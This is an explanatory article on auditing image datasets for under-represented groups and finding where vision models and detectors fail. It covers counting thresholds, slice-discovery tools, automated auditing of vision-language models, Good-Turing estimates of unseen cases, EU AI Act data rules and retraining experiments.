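By these figures, it labelled about 100 faces as women's, and eight of those labels were correct. An auditor who required at least 50 women and trusted the labels would conclude that the dataset had enough, when it had only 20. As with gun alerts, the false labels outnumber the correct ones because women are rare in the dataset.

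A model's guesses can still save work if people check them. Mousavi and colleagues had workers look for mistakes among the faces a model had labelled as women's, then search the remaining images if they needed more. On a set of 403 women and 591 men, 99.5% of the faces DeepFace labelled as women's were correct, and this method reduced the number of tasks from 80 to 14. On a set with 200 women among 3,000 faces, about half of the faces DeepFace labelled as women's were wrong, and the number of tasks rose from 51 to 97.

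Auditors can also allow for a model's errors statistically. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, did this for two face datasets, one of 10,000 computer-generated faces and one of 1,500 celebrity photographs. They used an existing model to predict each person's age and gender, and trained another to predict skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. The skin-type model was right for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrities. Three annotators also labelled every image by gender and skin type, for comparison with the models' predictions. The annotators rarely agreed fully on the two middle skin types, so the researchers merged those types.

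The researchers first tested whether a group's share of the dataset matched an expected share, such as half for women or the worldwide figure for a skin type. An ordinary test would not account for errors in the model's guesses, so they replaced some of the guesses with random labels drawn from the expected distribution, in proportion to the model's error rate. They repeated this several times and used the median result.

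For example, suppose a skin type should make up 12% of the faces, but the model finds it in 6% and is right about this skin type 80% of the time. Replacing 20% of the guesses raises the share to 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% = 7.2%. The difference from the expected share shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, so the test is less likely to report a mismatch.

With the correction, 20 of 135 such tests found no mismatch, compared with six without it. The corrected results mostly agreed with those based on the annotators' labels. For the generated faces, the corrected test wrongly reported a mismatch in four of 75 cases.

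The correction moves every result towards "no problem", and moves it further when the model is less accurate. It therefore can't reveal a gap that the model's errors have hidden, such as the shortage of women in the set that DeepFace mislabelled. Lafargue and colleagues accept some leniency because they don't want frequent false alarms to discourage people from using their method. That may suit a company's first check of its data, but someone looking for safety gaps should usually err towards false alarms, because having a person check a few hundred images unnecessarily does little harm compared with missing a gap.

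A group can meet its expected share of a dataset and still appear in few images. Wheelchair users make up 1.4% of the 9,005 images in the worked example. If they are 1% of the people a robot will meet, they exceed their expected share, but the dataset has only 15 images of them at night.

### How many images are enough?

Asudeh and colleagues leave the threshold to the auditor. They cite a rule of thumb from survey research that each minor subgroup needs 20 to 50 people. In their test, a model that predicted reoffending became more accurate for Hispanic women as the researchers added those women's records to its training data, and the improvement slowed at around 40 records. But they measured accuracy on only 20 women, so one different prediction would have changed it by five percentage points. The model also used just four attributes of each person. Street photographs vary in far more ways,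 so 40 images may well be too few for a detector.

The same count can also affect groups very differently. When Asudeh and colleagues removed all women whose race was recorded as "other" from the training data, the model was 39% accurate for these women. When they did the same for men of "other" race, the model was 59% accurate for those men. They suggest that the men resembled the rest of the training data more closely than the women did.

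Mousavi and colleagues found a similar contrast with images. One model, trained only on people without glasses, judged whether drivers' eyes were open. It was 91.5% accurate overall but 81% for people with glasses. Another model, trained only on white people, classified faces by gender. Its accuracy for Black people differed from its overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. All these groups would fall below any threshold, but the count alone can't show which failures matter most. A group above the threshold may still have a high error rate if its members vary a lot or are hard to see.

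The unit counted matters as much as the threshold. A dataset drawn from video could reach the threshold with many frames of one wheelchair user in one chair. Counting separate people, devices and places would better indicate what a detector can learn, but it requires records of which images show the same person, device or place.

### Tools and documentation

REVISE, a free tool that researchers at Princeton University released in 2020, automates part of this work for labelled image datasets. It analyses the objects and people in a dataset and where the pictures were taken, and it can estimate how far people are from the objects they appear with. In one large dataset, pictures of men with an organ tended to show them playing it, while women were often just in the same room. A count of images with a woman and an organ would have missed this difference. The same analysis could help separate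 people pushing a trolley from people standing near one.

Developers can also publish what they know about a dataset, so that others don't have to investigate it themselves. A datasheet or data card describes how the developers collected and labelled the images, what they left out, and which uses they consider suitable. The nuScenes data card, for example, lists the number of boxes in each category, so outsiders can see that wheelchairs are rare in the dataset.

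Category totals reveal rare objects but not rare combinations. A data card for the worked example might list 125 wheelchair users, 1,395 night scenes and 1,700 people holding something, and a reader would see no problem in those totals. Asudeh and colleagues propose adding coverage to a dataset's "nutritional label", a standard summary like the one on packaged food. Listing the broadest uncovered patterns would take only a few lines, and a robot maker could see from them that the data is unsuitable for a hospital's night shift.

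### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this checking compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, including its geography and how people behave there. Developers must examine the data for harmful biases, identify any "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent them from complying with the Act, and work out how to address those gaps and shortcomings.

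Under these rules, training a hospital system only on street scenes would be hard to justify, however many there were. But Article 10 doesn't set a minimum number of images, list the attributes to check or prescribe a method of counting. It would depend on the system's purpose and on how regulators interpret "sufficiently" whether 15 images of wheelchair users at night are enough.

Article 10 does not yet apply as of December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include several kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An amending law adopted in July 2026 postponed the rules to these dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Developers who follow those standards are presumed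 to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, and the others were still in development.

Many of the robots and cars that need to recognise people carrying things may never come directly under Article 10. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that for most purposes the Act doesn't apply directly to products in one section of its Annex I, including road vehicles. The laws for those products are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendments also exempt products covered by the Machinery Regulation, which would include many industrial robots. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements under that regulation.

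### Labels that reveal private information

An audit by skin tone or disability requires someone to record those attributes, and the records may be sensitive. A skin-tone label can suggest a person's ethnicity, and a wheelchair label can reveal something about their health. Asking about whole sets of images reduces the number of people who are labeled individually. But if a group of people is rare in the dataset, repeatedly halving the sets eventually singles out each of its members, who may have the most reason to worry about being identified.

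The European Union tried to balance these concerns in a new Article 4a of the amended AI Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must protect people's rights. The European Union extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. It intended the permission to apply before the high-risk rules so that developers could prepare.

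Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by labelling what the system needs to recognise instead of who the person is. A robot maker may need to know that an image shows a wheelchair from the side, but not the user's name or diagnosis. Labelling skin tone is harder to avoid, because comparing error rates between skin tones requires recording or estimating each person's skin tone.

### Choosing what to count

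The auditor's choice of attributes limits what a count can reveal. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) points out that the way people define subgroups determines which differences become visible. The worked example has 1,700 images of people holding something, but all 1,700 could show phones. The dataset would then have no one holding a large box, and the audit would not reveal that gap.

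An auditor could replace "holding something" with "phone", "bag", "umbrella" and "large box". This would expose the gap but also increase the number of cells from eight to 20. Separating manual from powered wheelchairs would increase it to 30. Each new distinction spreads the same images over more cells, so more cells fall below the threshold, and the auditor has to decide which shortages are worth fixing.

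People who know where a robot will work can suggest useful attributes, as can reports of earlier failures. A hospital porter might mention drip stands, and a warehouse worker might mention people walking backwards with pallet trucks. But a detector may also depend on something nobody would think to list, such as floor colour or camera height. A count by person, lighting and hands can look balanced even if every wheelchair in the training set is on a pale hospital floor.

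## Finding gaps that nobody thought to count

A developer can look for gaps by starting from a trained model's errors instead of listing attributes and counting them. Suppose a model misses 400 people in a test set, and 60 of them are standing beside drip stands. A program could find what those 60 images have in common, even if no label mentions drip stands. This is called slice discovery, where a "slice" is a subgroup of the data.

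### Sorting errors into clusters

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents an influential method for this search. The method needs a classifier and a set of labelled images that the classifier wasn't trained on, and it works in three steps.

CLIP converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It converts phrases into the same kind of embedding, so a photograph of someone with a drip stand should have an embedding close to that of the phrase "drip stand".

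Next, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from a fixed number of clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. For every image and cluster, the program calculates:

fit = cluster's share of all images × match with embedding × (match with true label × match with prediction)^γ

It assigns images to clusters according to this fit, recalculates each cluster's typical values, and repeats until the clusters stabilize. The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions matter. If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on what the images look like, so people with drip stands might share a cluster with everyone else in a hospital. If γ is very high, all the missed people could end up together, whatever they look like. A value in between can pick out people beside drip stands whom the classifier missed.

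Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, which removes what all pictures of people share. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to what remains.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known failing subgroups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made one subclass rare, at 1–10% of its class. In others, they introduced a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino found the known subgroup in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For rare subgroups in photographs, Domino's first phrase was the right name 35% of the time, and its top ten included it 57% of the time.

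Domino missed a known weakness in nearly two thirds of the cases. When a misleading correlation caused the weakness, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and say developers still need ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled images.

### From a cluster to a correct explanation

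Someone still has to work out what a cluster means. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that recognised objects in photographs. The students saw 20 images at a time, chosen by Domino, by a similar method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. They then described a group of images they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

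The researchers checked each description by finding up to 40 images that matched it. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions from Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching images.

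Clusters that looked tidy were no more reliable. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. This can happen because the methods look for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of skis, whether or not they are photographed against trees. In 200 pictures of skis against trees, it would miss 40, and a program could put 20 of those misses in one cluster. Anyone looking at that cluster would blame the trees, although they make no difference.

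The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each cluster. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

A developer should check an explanation for a model's errors before paying for new data. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for text data that tries to find every example matching a description, including those the model got right. If a robot maker did the same with images and found all the people beside drip stands, it could calculate how often its model misses them.

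### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods begin with the descriptions. *HiBug2* (2025) first tags the images with visual attributes, then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. Each group it finds already has a description, but the list of groups can be very long, and a combination of tags doesn't always capture how objects relate. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify which of the two is in front.

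In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used whole phrases instead. Their method, developed at Apple, examines each object in an image separately, so it suits detectors. A language model generates phrases describing situations where the detector might fail, and captions of the dataset's images supply more. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each phrase, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method keeps a phrase only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

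To test Zhang and colleagues' method, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of four detectors on more than 12,000 images and defined 21 kinds of failure. The method produced 102 groups, 74% of which matched one of these kinds, and together the groups covered 90% of the kinds. HiBug2 produced 3,666 groups, 36% of which matched, and together they covered 71%. When the researchers examined the ten objects that best fitted each kind of failure, 73% of the choices made by Zhang and colleagues' method were right, compared with 63% of HiBug2's.

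These scores are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. The researchers replaced all the detectors' other errors with correct answers, so the methods didn't have to separate the 21 kinds of failure from unrelated mistakes. Most of the success came from the language model's suggestions, which scored 62% on their own, compared with 21% for phrases from the captions. So the method is best at finding failures that someone with broad general knowledge might have guessed.

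*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes another new method that can help show whether a gap caused the errors. It uses a type of model that first predicts named features, such as hair colour, and then predicts the class from those features alone. The method groups the model's errors by feature. In some groups the model had got a feature wrong, while in others it had recognised the main features but still gave the wrong class, typically because the combination was rare in training. One such group in a set of face photographs was men with blond hair and no big nose, whose frequency was about 1.5%, compared with about 22% for women with the same features.

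In tests with known failing subgroups, 78–100% of the images that CB-SLICE ranked highest belonged to the right subgroup, compared with 41–86% for Domino on the same models. But CB-SLICE needs feature labels, so it can't identify a cause that isn't among those features.

Scores for the same method also vary between studies. On a set of bird photographs, Zhang and colleagues list Domino's score as 100%, but Konforti and colleagues measured 53–72%. Konforti and colleagues took their evaluation images from the training set, where land birds on water are rare. This may explain part of the difference, because a failing subgroup is easier to find when the evaluation set contains many examples of it. If the set contains none, a method that only sorts its errors will miss the subgroup.

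### Training a model to find failures

Generated images and questions can cover cases that the evaluation set lacks. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes AuditDM, a system that trains one vision-language model to find another's weaknesses. This "auditor" receives a photograph and can write a difficult question about it, a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture, or an instruction for editing the original.

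The model under test and several other models then answer the question. If the others agree on an answer and the tested model gives a different one, the system treats the tested model as wrong. This assumes that a question is answerable if the other models agree on it, and that the tested model is rarely right when all the others are wrong.

The auditor learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An attempt scores 1 if the tested model disagrees with the others and 0 if it agrees. The system then compares each score with the average for its group of attempts:

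advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts cause a disagreement. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

After 1,000 training steps, the auditor exposed errors in PaliGemma2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts. Without this training, the auditor succeeded in 21.4% of attempts. The researchers took the correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and people checked the cases where the two models disagreed. The auditor's questions were designed to cause errors, so 91.1% is not PaliGemma2-3B's usual error rate.

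AuditDM found more than 20 types of failure. The 3-billion-parameter model had particular trouble reading clocks, comparing sizes and recognising actions. A 28-billion-parameter version was worse than the small one at counting and recognising colours, and it more often reported things that weren't there. Small edits to objects unrelated to the question sometimes changed the larger model's answer.

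Liu and colleagues then had the auditor write one new example for each original training example, filtered the new ones, and trained the small model on both sets. The table compares this model with versions trained only on the original examples.

| Test | Small model, original data | Small model, with auditor's examples | Large model, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams (AI2D) | 76.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
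| Charts (ChartQA) | 54.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| Questions about scenes (GQA) | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Marking a described object (RefCOCO) | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |

Part of the improvement may come from having up to twice as many examples, rather than from targeting weaknesses. The gain was smaller for marking objects, because generating or editing a picture can move an object away from its original label. In a separate experiment with another model, Gemma3-4B, the score on POPE rose only from 85.1 to 85.5. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

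AuditDM also can't learn from a weakness that all its models share. If none of them recognises a person behind a cello case, they all give the same wrong answer and the auditor scores 0. Shared weaknesses are likely, because Udandarao and colleagues found that the web datasets they examined mostly lacked examples of the same concepts.

Later systems use different sources of feedback. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a separate model judges the answers, and the questioner learns to ask about less noticeable objects. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a small model for phones and similar devices. A stronger model tested it repeatedly, starting with a list of suspected weaknesses and rewriting every one by the end. The stronger model also found kinds of failure not on the list, including refusals to answer and nonsensical arithmetic. These systems test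 models that answer questions, so their results don't show how well the approach would work for a pedestrian detector.

### Do failures on generated images occur in real ones?

A generated picture may cause an error simply because it is generated. *Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?* (2025) reports that a standard pedestrian tracker often missed people in generated video, and suggests that this is partly because they differ from the real people in the tracker's training data. The tracker found more of them when the video was more realistic. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that vision-language models generally did worse on synthetic images than on real ones of similar complexity, although the synthetic images may also have had more unusual backgrounds and object sizes.

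Generated test images can also differ from the training set in more ways than the one requested. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked an image generator for plates on grass, and a classifier recognised only 2% of them. They then adapted the generator to produce plates like those in the classifier's training set, which usually have food on them. Accuracy on grass rose to 75%, compared with 90% normally. When they generated empty plates, it fell to 6%. The original failure had little to do with grass, because the unadapted generator almost always drew empty plates, so a developer who responded by collecting pictures of plates on grass would have filled the wrong gap.

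Other results are more encouraging. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) reports that failures found with one image generator also occurred with other generators and with real pictures from Google Image Search. *ImageNet-D* (2024) found that generated images that fooled some models fooled others about as reliably as difficult real photographs did. This shows that the failures weren't peculiar to one model, but not that they would occur with real objects.

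*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) compared models' errors on real pictures of bears and big cats with their errors on pictures from four modern image generators. For models trained only on generated pictures, higher error on generated pictures generally meant higher error on real ones. But a model can do well on generated pictures and badly on real ones, and a developer who tests only on generated pictures would miss this.

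A developer can separate the generator's effect from the object's by testing ordinary scenes too. Suppose a detector misses 5% of real people with empty hands, 30% of generated people with empty hands, and 70% of generated people with cello cases. The first 25-point difference comes from the generator. The other 40 points may come from the cello case, or from something the generator tends to add to it, such as a dark stage. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) proposes a more exact comparison, which pairs each real object with a synthetic copy and measures how differently an algorithm performs on the two. The paper tries this with rocks in images of lunar terrain. For the cello cases, the developer could first test the detector on a few dozen photographs of real people carrying them before collecting more.

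### Estimating how much is still unseen

No one can test a system on a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined. But it is possible to estimate how often such situations will occur, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a hospital has records of 100,000 encounters between its robots and people, including those in the training and test sets, and staff have sorted them into kinds, such as "person pushing a drip stand". The Good–Turing estimate is:

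chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

To see why, we can imagine that one of the recorded encounters happened after all the others. It would have been new only if its kind appears exactly once in the records. If 400 kinds appear exactly once, this is true of 400 of the 100,000 encounters, or 0.4%. The next real encounter is in almost the same position, with 100,000 earlier encounters instead of 99,999, so its chance of being new is also about 0.4%. At 1,000 encounters a day, the robots would at first meet about four people a day in a kind of situation not in the records.

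The algebra gives the same result. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n encounters is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all kinds. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that an encounter is of a kind not seen in n − 1 other encounters.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones will come from the same mix as the recorded ones. Records from an adult ward are therefore of little use for a children's ward. Video frames of the same visit are also not independent. If 20 frames of one visitor with a cello case count as 20 encounters, that kind of encounter no longer appears exactly once, and the estimate will be too low. Staff should count each visit once to avoid this error.

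The result also depends on how finely staff divide the encounters, because nothing is ever new if "person" is the only kind, and almost everything is new if every individual is a separate kind. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights should count as an unusual case for a robotaxi. A useful division would separate situations that a detector might handle differently. People need to do the sorting, or at least check it, because a detector that labels a person with a box as "carton" would leave that encounter out of the records.

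An unseen kind isn't necessarily dangerous. If the detector fails in one in 20 encounters with unseen kinds, four such encounters a day would cause about one failure every five days. The one-in-20 figure has to come from elsewhere, such as tests in which engineers withhold some known kinds from training. The estimate also can't identify the missing kinds, so developers can't use it to decide what to photograph.

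### When surprises are many and rare

Collecting and fixing failures works well if a few kinds cause most of them. In slides on driverless-car safety, Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise about once every million miles. One car has 100 possible kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000. Both cars drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every problem they see. The table adds Good–Turing estimates to Koopman's example.

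| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of an unseen kind | Practically zero | About 99% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

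The second car is hardly any safer after a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail problem, because most of the risk lies in the long "tail" of very rare events. The two cars can be told apart by counting the kinds of surprise seen exactly once, but not by counting all the surprises. If almost all of an operator's incident reports describe something new, the operator has reason to doubt that fixing problems one at a time will be enough.

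The figure of 100,000 kinds is an illustration, and Koopman's slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The example also assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. Better training on people with cello cases might also help a detector recognise people with surfboards, and then the car would improve faster than the table suggests. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly recommends that engineers generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations, but adds that this may not be enough, so vehicles will also need to cope with situations that nobody foresaw.

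Tech Brew (2026) describes unusual situations as a barrier to the widespread use of driverless vehicles. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gives the hypothetical example of a car encountering a disco ball.

### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system's inadequate specification or performance. One such hazard would be a car failing to detect someone behind a large box because its training set included nobody like that.

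The standard includes a section on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on monitoring vehicles after release, according to the contents list in ISO's preview. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, summarises the standard's aim in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. A developer must show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of encountering further unsafe ones is "sufficiently low".

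To be 95% confident that unknown hazardous scenarios occur less than once per million kilometres, a developer's cars would have to drive about three million kilometres without encountering one, assuming such events are independent. A major software update could introduce new weaknesses, so some of that evidence might no longer apply. The cars would also need to drive in the places and seasons where customers will use them, and someone would have to notice every hazardous event, including those that caused no harm.

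In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry safety standards for concentrating on hazards that engineers have identified and for assuming that a person supervises the vehicle. They argue that the range of safety concerns is much wider without a driver, because the vehicle operates in an open world.

Models with broad training may reduce the number of missed objects. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tested ten such models on PeSOTIF, a set of difficult driving images designed for the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. The models were more robust than two conventional detectors at recognising that objects were present, but less precise at locating them. If such a model runs fast enough, a vehicle could use it as a second check on a conventional detector.

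### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A system can also try to detect during operation that an image is unlike its training data. A common method is to store the embeddings of the training images and raise an alarm if a new image's embedding is too far from them. The robot might then slow down or ask a person for help. In the essay on edge cases, Koopman calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero", but says the industry needs to take its effectiveness seriously.

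*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such alarms for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. One checks whether the model's internal features are far from those in its training data, and the other checks whether the robot's successive plans contradict each other. In some failures, the features were close to the training data, but contradictory plans triggered the second alarm. In others, both features and plans looked normal for so long that the alarms came late or not at all.

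False alarms limit how sensitive such a system can be. Suppose that four of a hospital robot's 1,000 daily encounters are of unseen kinds, and that the alarm detects 90% of these but also goes off in 2% of familiar encounters. It would raise about 24 alarms a day, fewer than four of them for something new. Twenty unnecessary pauses a day may be acceptable in a hospital corridor, but sudden braking on a road can cause a crash. Uber's test car in Tempe waited a second before braking because the company was worried about false alarms.

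The alarm is also least useful when an unfamiliar situation looks like a familiar one. If a large carton hides almost all of a person, the image closely resembles the thousands of carton images in a warehouse robot's training set. Its embedding is close to theirs, so the robot detects nothing unusual and may treat the person as a stationary box.

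## Whether filling the gap cures the failure

When a detector often fails on one group of people or objects, developers tend to want more training examples of that group. *DROW* (2016) describes a laser-based detector that recognised wheelchairs well but often confused walking frames with them. Its developers suggested that it needed more examples of walking frames, since wheelchairs dominated the training set. They may have been right, but walking frames could also be harder to identify from a laser scan. Retraining the detector with more walking frames would test the developers' explanation.

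### Testing whether a gap caused the errors

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot's detector often misses people carrying boxes. To test whether missing data is the cause, the developer trains three versions. The first uses the original training set, the second adds 1,000 ordinary images, and the third adds 1,000 images of people carrying boxes. The model, the number of training steps and the confidence threshold stay the same, and the added images come from the same cameras and annotators. The developer then tests all three versions on new images.

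| Training set | Miss rate, people carrying boxes (%) | Miss rate, people with empty hands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 5.0 |
| Original plus 1,000 ordinary images | 37 | 4.6 |
| Original plus 1,000 images with boxes | 18 | 4.8 |

The second version is needed because extra images of any kind may help. Without it, the developer would credit the box images with the full 22-point drop, although ordinary images would have produced three of those points. The benefit specific to box images is 37 − 18 = 19 points.

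The difference also has to be larger than chance could produce. If the test set has 400 people carrying boxes, the margin of error on the 19-point difference is about six points. With only 40 such people, it would be about 19 points, so the box images might have made no difference at all. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the images, so the developer should train each version several times.

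A clear result would show that a shortage of box images caused about half of this detector's misses of people carrying boxes. It wouldn't prove that the shortage caused any particular accident. A failed test wouldn't rule out the training set as a cause, because the new images might all show the same box, or the model might be too small to benefit from them.

The test also works in reverse. A developer whose detector works well on people holding boxes can replace the training images of them with ordinary ones, retrain the detector, and see whether it starts to miss them. This requires no new pictures of boxes, but it is only possible if the training set already has plenty.

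### Images that differ in one feature

A developer who can't retrain a detector can still test what affects its accuracy. Suppose someone photographs 200 people twice, once holding a box and once without it, in the same place and pose. The detector misses 46 people only when they hold the box and six only when they don't. The box raises the miss rate by (46 − 6) ÷ 200, or 20 percentage points. This shows that the box matters, but not why. A box hides part of the body, which could make the person harder to detect whatever the training set contained.

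Image-editing models can produce such pairs easily, but an edit may change more than the developer intended. In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026) studied a camera that watches an operator's hands at a saw so that a safety system can respond when a hand enters the danger zone. They used an image generator to add accessories such as gloves, jewellery and tattoos to the hands in 3,591 test photographs, leaving the background almost unchanged. A detector trained on real photographs had an average precision of 86.7% on the originals and 39.4% on the edited copies. On the 1,000 test photographs that showed real gloves, it scored 74.0%, so the drop on the edited copies was 3.7 times as large as the drop on real gloves.

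The generator may have moved some of the hands. A program that locates finger joints placed them, on average, 22% of the hand's size away from their original positions, although part of that shift probably comes from the program's errors on gloved hands. The researchers scored the edited pictures against the original bounding boxes, so a correct detection of a hand that had moved could count as an error.

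### Tracing an error to training images

A developer may also want to know which training images contributed to a particular error. The direct way is to remove one image, retrain, and see whether the error changes. With 100,000 images, that would take 100,000 training runs, so researchers often estimate the effect with an influence function:

change in test loss after removing image z ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

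Here n is the number of training images. The gradient g_z measures how the loss on image z responds to small changes in each of the model's internal numbers, and g_test is the gradient for the image with the error. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves. If the result is negative, removing z would reduce the error, so z was contributing to it.

The method might trace a Florida gun detector's false alarm over a clarinet to training images of rifles held at the shoulder. It can also find mislabelled images, such as one in which an annotator left a wheelchair user unmarked. But it can only rank images in the training set, so it can't identify the missing images that would have prevented the error. The estimates can also be poor for large networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum. A developer should therefore check them by correcting or removing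 the suspect images and retraining.

### Adding real pictures of failures

A few well-chosen images can help. In *iTeach* (Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues, 2024), a person wearing a mixed-reality headset sees what a robot detects, corrects its mistakes on the spot and starts retraining. The researchers tried this with a detector of doors and door handles, adding about ten corrected images per round to a training set of 524. After four rounds and 40 new images, average precision had risen from 73.2% to 77.2%. Two more rounds did not improve it further.

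Most of the gain was for handles, which rose from 64.1% to 71.6%, while doors went from 82.4% to 82.8%. The corrections therefore seem to have helped where the detector was weaker. But the researchers didn't compare the corrections with 40 ordinary images, and the scores moved up and down by a point or two between rounds. The researchers suspect that beyond a certain point, variety matters more than the number of images.

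One study of driving data comes closer to the full test. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* compared randomly chosen training data with data selected for bicycles and motorcycles. The targeted data improved detection of those two categories, while the overall gain stayed the same. This result is expected if a shortage of such scenes caused some of the errors.

### Adding generated or edited people

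Pictures of rare situations can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so many developers generate them. Bhardwaj and colleagues made an edited copy of each of their 6,507 training images, trained a detector on both sets, and then trained it briefly on the real images alone. On real gloves, average precision rose from 74.0% to 92.1%. On all the real test images, including the gloves, it rose from 86.7% to 95.4%.

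The larger gain for gloves suggests that the edited images helped with what the original set lacked. However, the improved detector trained on twice as many images and for up to 245 passes through its data, compared with 75 for the original. It would be fairer to compare it with a detector trained for just as long on copies with an irrelevant edit, such as a different wall colour. The researchers trained each version only three times, and the gain for gloves was not statistically significant. The gain was just 1.1 points on a stricter measure that rewards closely fitting boxes, which matter for a system that must judge how close a hand is to a blade.

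Training on generated pictures of people carrying things has had mixed results. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked with models that list a pedestrian's features, such as a backpack or a bald head. They generated pictures of people with features that the models recognised poorly, then added blur and noise to imitate security camera footage. The table shows F1 scores for paper bags on three datasets. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

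| Generated images per real one | RAPv1 | RAPv2 | RAPzs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8 | 42.9 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 51.1 | 41.1 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 49.3 | 45.1 | 23.4 |

On RAPzs, whose test images show people who don't appear in its training images, adding three generated images per real one more than tripled the score, but with five, much of that gain disappeared. On RAPv2, generated images made little difference. For short skirts, every amount tested lowered the score on all three datasets. A developer therefore has to test each feature separately, and should choose the number of generated images on a validation set, because picking the best of several test scores would exaggerate the benefit.

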